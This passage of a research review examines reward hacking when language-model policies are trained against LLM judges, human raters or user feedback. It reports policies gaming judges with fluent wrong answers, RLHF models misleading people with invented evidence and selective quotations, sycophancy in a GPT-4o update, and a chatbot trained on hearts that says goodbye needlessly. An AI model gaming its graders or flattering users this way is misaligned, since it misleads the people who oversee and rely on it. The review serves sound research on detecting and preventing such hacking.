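Suppose two answers each lead by 1 point, one on a single criterion and the other on four criteria worth 0.25 each. With $f$ = 0.5, both leads average 0.5. But the lead from one criterion vanishes in half of all steps, while the lead from four vanishes only when all four drop out, which happens one time in 16. A shortcut that satisfies one generic criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation of their results.

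They trained on medical and science questions without retrieval, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost at least 20 times as much, as the gold evaluator. The table shows average gold scores late in training, on benchmarks outside the training data:

| Policy | Medicine: all criteria | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science: all criteria | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
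| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slows the decline in score more than it raises the peak. With all criteria, the largest policy's medical score peaked at 31.2 around step 240, and dropping half the criteria gave a peak of 31.5. A developer who could tell when to stop would have done about as well without dropout. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600 with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

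Dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer cover everything a good answer needs. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, scoring 27.0 in medicine. This weighting may concentrate the reward on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

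Duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria measure the same thing and each is dropped independently half the time, at least one remains in 75% of steps. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together reduces that to 50%. Dropping criteria in groups improved gold scores further in both subjects and at every model size, but each setting had only one training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

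The experiment provides almost no evidence about citations. The science benchmark includes criteria for citations, but the gold evaluator marked fewer than 1% of these as met for each of the 8B and 4B policies, none of which could look anything up.

### The judge's ability and the policy's

Perhaps a judge is safe as long as it is much more capable than the policy. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested this idea on school-level maths problems, with policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and judges from several model families. The judges saw a solution but not the correct answer. The gold evaluator was software that compared the policy's result with a reference answer, so it shared no preferences with the judges. The table shows results on 200 new problems after 150 steps:

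| Source of reward | Policy | Share the judge accepted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.65 → 0.93 | 0.61 → 0.44 |
| Reference answers | 0.5B | – | 0.33 → 0.32 |
| Reference answers | 1.5B | – | 0.61 → 0.65 |

Across 12 combinations of judge and policy, average accuracy never rose by more than 0.04, too little to distinguish from chance. The 1.5B policy provides better evidence of hacking than the 0.5B policy, because its accuracy stayed flat or fell under the judges but improved with correct rewards, by 5.4 percentage points on a larger set of 500 problems. The largest rise in acceptance, from 0.57 to 0.91, occurred with the 0.5B policy, which didn't detectably improve even with correct rewards, so the judge may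 not be the cause of its lack of progress.

The wrong answers that the judges accepted were fluent solutions with a faulty set-up or an arithmetic error. They contained no strange strings or messages to the judge, so a developer who skimmed a few would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

To measure the extent of hacking, Wang took the wrong answers that a judge would have rejected before training and estimated what share it now accepted. This share tended to be lower for judges that had been better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training (correlation −0.69). It correlated more weakly with the gap in ability between judge and policy (−0.30), and that correlation could be due to chance.

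One planned comparison went against the idea that a larger gap gives more protection. The 3B judge is about six times the size of the 0.5B policy, while the 7B judge is about five times the size of the 1.5B policy. Yet the 3B judge accepted half of the formerly rejectable wrong answers after about 26 steps, while the 7B judge took about 90 steps to reach that level. With 12 combinations, Wang could not formally separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap.

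Across model families, a judge's size was a poor predictor of how many of those wrong answers it would accept. By the end of training, three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters accepted 37% (Qwen), 67% (Llama) and 85% (OLMo) of them. Accuracy before training was also only a rough predictor, since the Llama and OLMo judges had started with almost the same AUC (0.84 and 0.83). All the judges answered yes or no without reasoning, and the training had no KL penalty, which limits how far the results apply to larger systems.

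### More accurate verdicts and better policies

How a judge reports its verdict also affects training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained two small policies on medical and science rubrics, with either a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. Three larger models voted on whether the judge's verdicts were correct, and GPT-OSS-120B graded the trained policies. The study used no retrieval and no human evaluators.

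| Change to the judge's instructions | Accuracy of verdicts | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Score each criterion from 0 to 10, not true or false | Usually higher with Qwen, always lower with GPT-OSS-20B | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons |
| Give the verdict first, then explain it | Highest of three formats in 5 of 8 settings | Best of three formats in 12 of 16 |
| Check all criteria in one call | Lower in 7 of 8 settings | Better in only 6 of 16 |

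The clearest mismatch is in the first row, where scoring from 0 to 10 made GPT-OSS-20B a less accurate judge but produced better policies in seven of its eight comparisons. It also reduced ties between answers, and for GRPO a judge that separates the answers can be more useful than a somewhat more accurate one that doesn't.

These gains are small. The largest gain with GPT-OSS-20B was from 0.557 to 0.589 on a science benchmark, and several others were within the variation between repeated runs. Also, GPT-OSS-20B and the final grader are from the same family, so they may share preferences.

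The second row seems to conflict with the Meta and Yale study, in which more reasoning before the score led to higher gold scores, but those researchers had trained their judges to reason. Zhang and colleagues used untrained judges and suggest that a weak judge's mistaken explanation can make its verdict less accurate. Putting the verdict first helped the 3-billion-parameter judge most.

Checking all criteria together takes fewer calls, but it made the small judge give credit more readily, especially for criteria near the beginning and middle of the list. A policy could therefore earn undeserved credit because of where a criterion appeared.

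### Training that misleads people

Human raters can be exploited too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers supplied the passages, so the model didn't have to retrieve anything. The correct answers came from three to five people who had worked without a time limit.

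The reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of arguments on this kind of task and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Thirty-five paid evaluators then judged answers the model gave before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. They could consult the passage but had three minutes per question.

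| Measure | Reward from task ratings | Reward from general preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in answers that people approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points |
| Wrong answers that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Share of all human verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |

The model's accuracy barely changed, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. When the reward came from task ratings, people were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. When the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, the model's accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The ratings therefore caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

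Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or included irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent and used invented evidence or selective quotations. Evaluators used the full three minutes in both conditions, so they weren't simply putting in less effort. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read, so few people could have checked an argument against the whole text. More time might have reduced the effect, but programmers who had ten minutes to judge a piece of code still approved 47.9% of wrong programs after the model was trained, compared with 29.6% before. The reward in that experiment came from simple automated tests, not human ratings.

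The model was based on Llama 2, from 2023. Later studies have mostly used language models as evaluators. Wang describes a 2026 study by Zhou in which policies trained on maths raised a judge's pass rate while their accuracy stayed flat. Judges from other model families also accepted the policies' errors. A 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, which Wang cites, found that weakening the judge sped up hacking.

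GopherCite's rule that quotations must match their source would stop invented quotations, one of the tactics that Wen and colleagues observed, but it would not stop selective ones.

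## Evidence from answer systems in public use

Companies that run answer systems can evaluate a newly trained policy with an A/B test. They randomly assign some users to the new policy and the rest to the old one, then compare how the two groups behave. The test covers questions people really ask, at a scale no panel of raters could match, but it mostly measures whether answers pleased users rather than whether they were correct.

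### RedNote's requirements and goals

One of the more detailed accounts comes from the Chinese platform RedNote, where Wu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model called SearchLLM. The model plans how to answer a query, chooses among passages that other software has retrieved from users' posts, the web and live data tools, and writes the answer. They trained it on 500,000 real queries, including some that had led users to complain.

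The reward separates nine hard requirements from 11 softer goals. The hard requirements cover made-up content in the opening sentence and in individual claims, errors of general knowledge, refusing when there is no evidence, readability, contradictions within an answer or with earlier turns, format and length. The softer goals include addressing the real question, using helpful and varied evidence, putting the main point first and avoiding repetition. Software checks format and length, and DeepSeek-R1 judges the other 18 criteria. The reward system takes a lot of computing power and ran on 16 of the 18 server nodes in the experiments.

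Two groups of experts calibrate the judges. The blind group scores an answer from the query and the text alone. The assisted group also sees the judge's reasoning and the evidence it cites, which helps them catch plausible errors but could also anchor them to the judge's verdict. When the groups disagree, senior experts decide and clarify the scoring rules. Before a new version of a judge goes into use, it must do at least as well as the old one on a fixed test set and run stably alongside the live system.

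This comes close to the comparison that TREC's citation labels lacked, in which people would label the same items with and without a model's suggestion. But if the judge overlooks a subtle error, the blind group may miss it for lack of evidence, and the assisted group may miss it because the judge didn't flag it. If both miss it, the groups agree and the answer never reaches a senior expert.

In 86.5% of 2,800 pairs of answers, the reward system gave a higher score to the answer experts preferred overall, counting ties as half (the paper calls this measure AUC). A model trained to reason in writing before scoring did so in 70.9% of pairs, and a judge using model-written rubrics did so in 72.1%. The reward system's advantage was largest on made-up claims, where it matched experts' labels 91.9% of the time, compared with 52.9% for the reasoning model and 66.8% for the rubric judge. On errors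 of general knowledge, it was only slightly ahead, with 85.8% against 84.2% for both alternatives.

The 2,800 pairs came from earlier versions of the model and from human writers. The 86.5 therefore measures agreement on those answers, not on answers from a policy trained against these judges.

### A gate that weakens as requirements are added

If developers simply add up 20 scores, a policy can make up for an invented fact by being concise and well organised. Wu and colleagues try to prevent this by multiplying the softer score by a "gate":

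$$R = B \times U, \qquad B = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{s_i + \delta}{1 + \delta}\right)^{1/m}$$

$U$ is the weighted average of the softer scores. $B$ is the gate, a geometric mean of the $m$ hard scores, each between 0 and 1. The smoothing constant $\delta$ is 0.01. Without it, a single hard score of zero would make the whole reward zero, and its logarithm, which the calculation uses, would be undefined.

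An answer that meets every requirement has a gate of 1 and keeps its full softer score. If it fails one requirement completely and meets the rest, the failed one contributes 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, and the gate is the $m$-th root of that:

| Number of hard requirements | Gate after one total failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.60 |

The gate weakens as developers add requirements, because each requirement an answer meets reduces the effect of one it fails. With nine requirements, an answer about jellyfish that opens with an invented fact but has a softer score of 0.9 would receive a reward of 0.54. An accurate but dull answer with a softer score of 0.5 would receive 0.50, so training would favour the answer with the invented fact.

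Such reversals may be uncommon, because they occur only when the accurate answer's softer score is less than 60% of its rival's. The gate is also much stricter than an average of 20 equally weighted scores, in which one failure lowers the result by only 0.05. But a developer who adds a tenth or twentieth requirement to make a system safer would weaken the penalty for breaking any of the others.

Using the lowest hard score as the gate would avoid the dilution. Zhong, Cai and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* to evaluate answers at the Chinese search company Baidu. Their LLM judge scores five qualities from 0 to 2, and a zero on any of them fails the answer. The drawback of using a minimum as a training reward is that fixing only one of two total failures does not raise an answer's reward.

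### What RedNote's tests found

Wu and colleagues compared the gated reward with a weighted sum of the same scores. Both policies started from a model trained only on example answers, and the reward system graded the results:

| Criteria | Starting model | Weighted sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: made-up content | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Hard: basic quality | 0.968 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Hard: format and length | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
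| Softer: fit to the query | 0.917 | 0.964 | 0.996 |
| Softer: use of evidence | 0.581 | 0.586 | 0.709 |
| Softer: variety of claims | 0.922 | 0.974 | 0.983 |
| Softer: usability | 0.794 | 0.860 | 0.910 |

The final scores don't support Wu and colleagues' argument that a weighted sum sacrifices hard requirements for softer goals. The weighted sum improved all three groups of hard requirements and scored slightly higher than the gate on basic quality. The gate's biggest advantage was in the use of evidence, a softer goal. The same judges supplied both the reward and these scores, so the gains may be inflated.

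A blind comparison of answers to 1,000 queries gives more independent evidence. Experts preferred the gated policy's answers more often than those of the alternatives. They judged the answers on factual consistency, safety, richness, conciseness and logic, which are largely the qualities the reward was designed to capture.

RedNote then ran an A/B test in which each version served 10% of live traffic. "Valid consumption", the share of sessions in which a user spends more than five seconds on the answer, rose by 1.03%. Repeat searches, in which a user immediately rewords the query, fell by 2.81%. Both changes were statistically significant. RedNote also has people audit a daily sample for severe faults such as safety risks and obvious fabrications. Wu and colleagues report that these faults stayed minimal.

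The baseline in the live test was the starting model, which had no reinforcement learning. The test is therefore evidence that training against calibrated judges is better than skipping that training, but it does not show how judge rewards compare with human ones or how the gate compares with a weighted sum.

The engagement figures also do not measure accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about lumps on a succulent's leaves. The starting model correctly names the disease, anthracnose, but wrongly calls it bacterial and recommends antibiotics. SearchLLM identifies it as fungal and recommends a fungicide. A user who believed the first answer might well have read it for more than five seconds and not searched again, so both measures would have counted it as a success.

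### Tencent's advertising assistant

Advertisers on Tencent's platform ask an assistant about matters such as account settings and the rules for financial adverts. In this setting an invented web link can cost a customer money. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Industrial RAG*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model for the task with a four-part reward:

$$R = R_{\text{faithful}} + R_{\text{style}} + 2R_{\text{safe}} + 2R_{\text{links}}$$

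Tencent's own model, Hunyuan TurboS, judges faithfulness, style and safety. It judges faithfulness by comparing the answer with a reference answer, and it scores style and safety from 0 to 10. Software scores the links. A link passes if it appears in the retrieved evidence, or if it belongs to an approved site and the page loads.

An invented address is unlikely to pass the link check, but an irrelevant page on an approved site will pass. Valid links also earn a positive reward, which could train a policy to add unnecessary links.

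Human experts used a set of 3,000 questions to measure how often answers contained made-up or unsupported content. With the old retrieval method, reinforcement learning lowered the rate from 1.17% to 0.17%. With a new method that follows relationships between products, rules and procedures, the rate fell from 0.47% to 0.13%. If the experts checked one answer per question, the number of these answers fell from 35 to five with the old method and from 14 to four with the new one. These comparisons are more informative about the reward than the live test, because each kept the retrieval method the same and people judged the results. With the new retrieval method, accuracy improved only slightly, from 8.10 to 8.26 out of 10.

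For the live test, Tencent ran the new system on half its traffic for two weeks. The baseline used the old retrieval and a different model, DeepSeek-V3. A separate live test examined the new retrieval:

| Measure | Baseline | New retrieval test | Full system test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.21% | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| Dislikes | 0.26% | 0.18% | 0.14% |
| Made-up links | 0.0041% | – | 0.0003% |

Likes rose by 28.6% and dislikes fell by 46.2% in the test of the full system. But the retrieval test produced the same rise in likes and two-thirds of the fall in dislikes, so better retrieval may explain most of the improvement. Made-up links fell by 92.7%, but the new system also has a filter that removes them after the model writes its answer. The live results therefore can't establish how much the reward contributed.

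### Likes and hearts as a reward

Tencent used likes to evaluate a policy. Companies can also train on likes, but the two best-documented cases come from general chat rather than from systems that search and cite sources.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

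Automated evaluations generally looked good before the release, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and tests of user approval are poorly suited to detecting it because sycophantic answers tend to win approval.

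OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The update combined several changes, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the later account, it added that it would test for sycophancy before releases and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good.

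Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment at Meta, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, using the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from Meta's chatbot. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, but users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in the second week. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a million replies to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave in live tests.

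None of those ten versions had been optimised for hearts. To find out what happens when one is, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All had the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts, live test | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
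| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each version answered about a million prompts, but hearts are so rare that the margin of error for the 9.7% still runs from about 1% to 19%.

In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The most heavily trained version began to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving, sometimes in every turn. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

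The goodbyes probably account for little of the 28% rise in hearts. If saying "bye" doubled a reply's chance of getting a heart, adding it to an extra 2.1% of replies would raise the total by about 2%. Han and colleagues found that the model's tone had become more cheerful, and that the gains were greatest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The length of the replies hardly changed.

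The reward model had correctly predicted that hearts would increase. Much of the problem was the hearts themselves. Users give them for a pleasant exchange, and they leave out much of what makes an answer useful, so a more accurate model of hearts would not have prevented the loss of helpfulness.

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness, a condition similar to RedNote's gate. PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *Perplexity details research on SFT+RL pipeline for accurate, efficient AI answers*, reports that the search company Perplexity also combines a measure of correctness with user preference. In a post that traeai reproduced in April 2026, Perplexity said the resulting model already handled a significant share of its daily traffic.

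### Checking judges against user behaviour

RedNote's live measures assume that reading for longer and not searching again are signs of satisfaction. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, tested similar assumptions on AI overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results. They collected 6,589 queries from a commercial search engine and 554 from a laboratory study. In both, the person who had searched rated the overview from 1 to 5. The table shows how well different predictors correlated with those ratings:

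| Predictor | Search engine | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge of faithfulness (RAGAs) | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| LLM judge of relevance to the question (TruLens) | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, asked to predict satisfaction | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Rule based on clicks and reworded queries | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Rule based on dwell time | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| STaRS, a language model that interprets behaviour and content | 0.46 | 0.41 |

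The behaviour rules did poorly even though they also used a quality score for the overview. One reason is that behaviour is ambiguous. In ordinary search, spending more than 30 seconds on a page usually means the page was useful. When the page is listed below an AI overview, it could mean that the overview left something out or made the reader curious about a related topic.

These correlations are for single queries, so they don't invalidate an A/B test, which averages out random misreadings of behaviour but not consistent ones. For example, if the new policy's answers take longer to read, more users will pass the five-second mark whether or not the answers are better.

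The near-zero correlation for faithfulness may mean that the judge is bad at detecting unfaithful answers, or that users don't notice them. The second explanation would fit the Search Arena votes, where irrelevant citations were also associated with winning. If users don't notice unfaithful answers, their satisfaction can help confirm the judge's verdict that an answer was useful, but a company needs people who read the sources to confirm that the sources support it.

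Wang and colleagues propose using predicted satisfaction as a training reward. But their predictor relies partly on what users did after seeing an answer, and that data doesn't exist for an answer a policy has just written. Without data on user behaviour, the correlation for an untrained version of the predictor on search-engine queries fell from 0.41 to 0.35, about the same as the correlation from asking a language model directly.

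Baidu faces the same shortage of feedback. Clicks used to indicate which documents were useful, but people who read a generated answer may never open one. Zhong and colleagues therefore use language models in place of user feedback. The models check an answer's claims against new searches and judge whether it meets the need behind the query. If it passes, they grade how much each document contributed, from 0 to 4, and the grades help train the system to choose documents. When this feedback replaced clicks as the training signal, the share of answers that passed Baidu's automatic evaluation rose by 4.2 percentage points. In blind comparisons with the old answers, the share of new answers that people judged better exceeded the share they judged worse by 4.8 points.

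Zhong and colleagues report both measures for ten upgrades to the system, a rare comparison of an LLM judge with people on changes to a working search engine. The judge and the people agreed that all ten were improvements but agreed much less on how large they were, with a correlation of only 0.36 between the sizes of the gains. People's favourite upgrade, which cuts irrelevant text from documents before the model reads them, had a net gain of 8.9 points, more than three times that of the upgrade the judge rated highest. The list contains only successful upgrades, so it doesn't show how often the judge would approve a change that people dislike.
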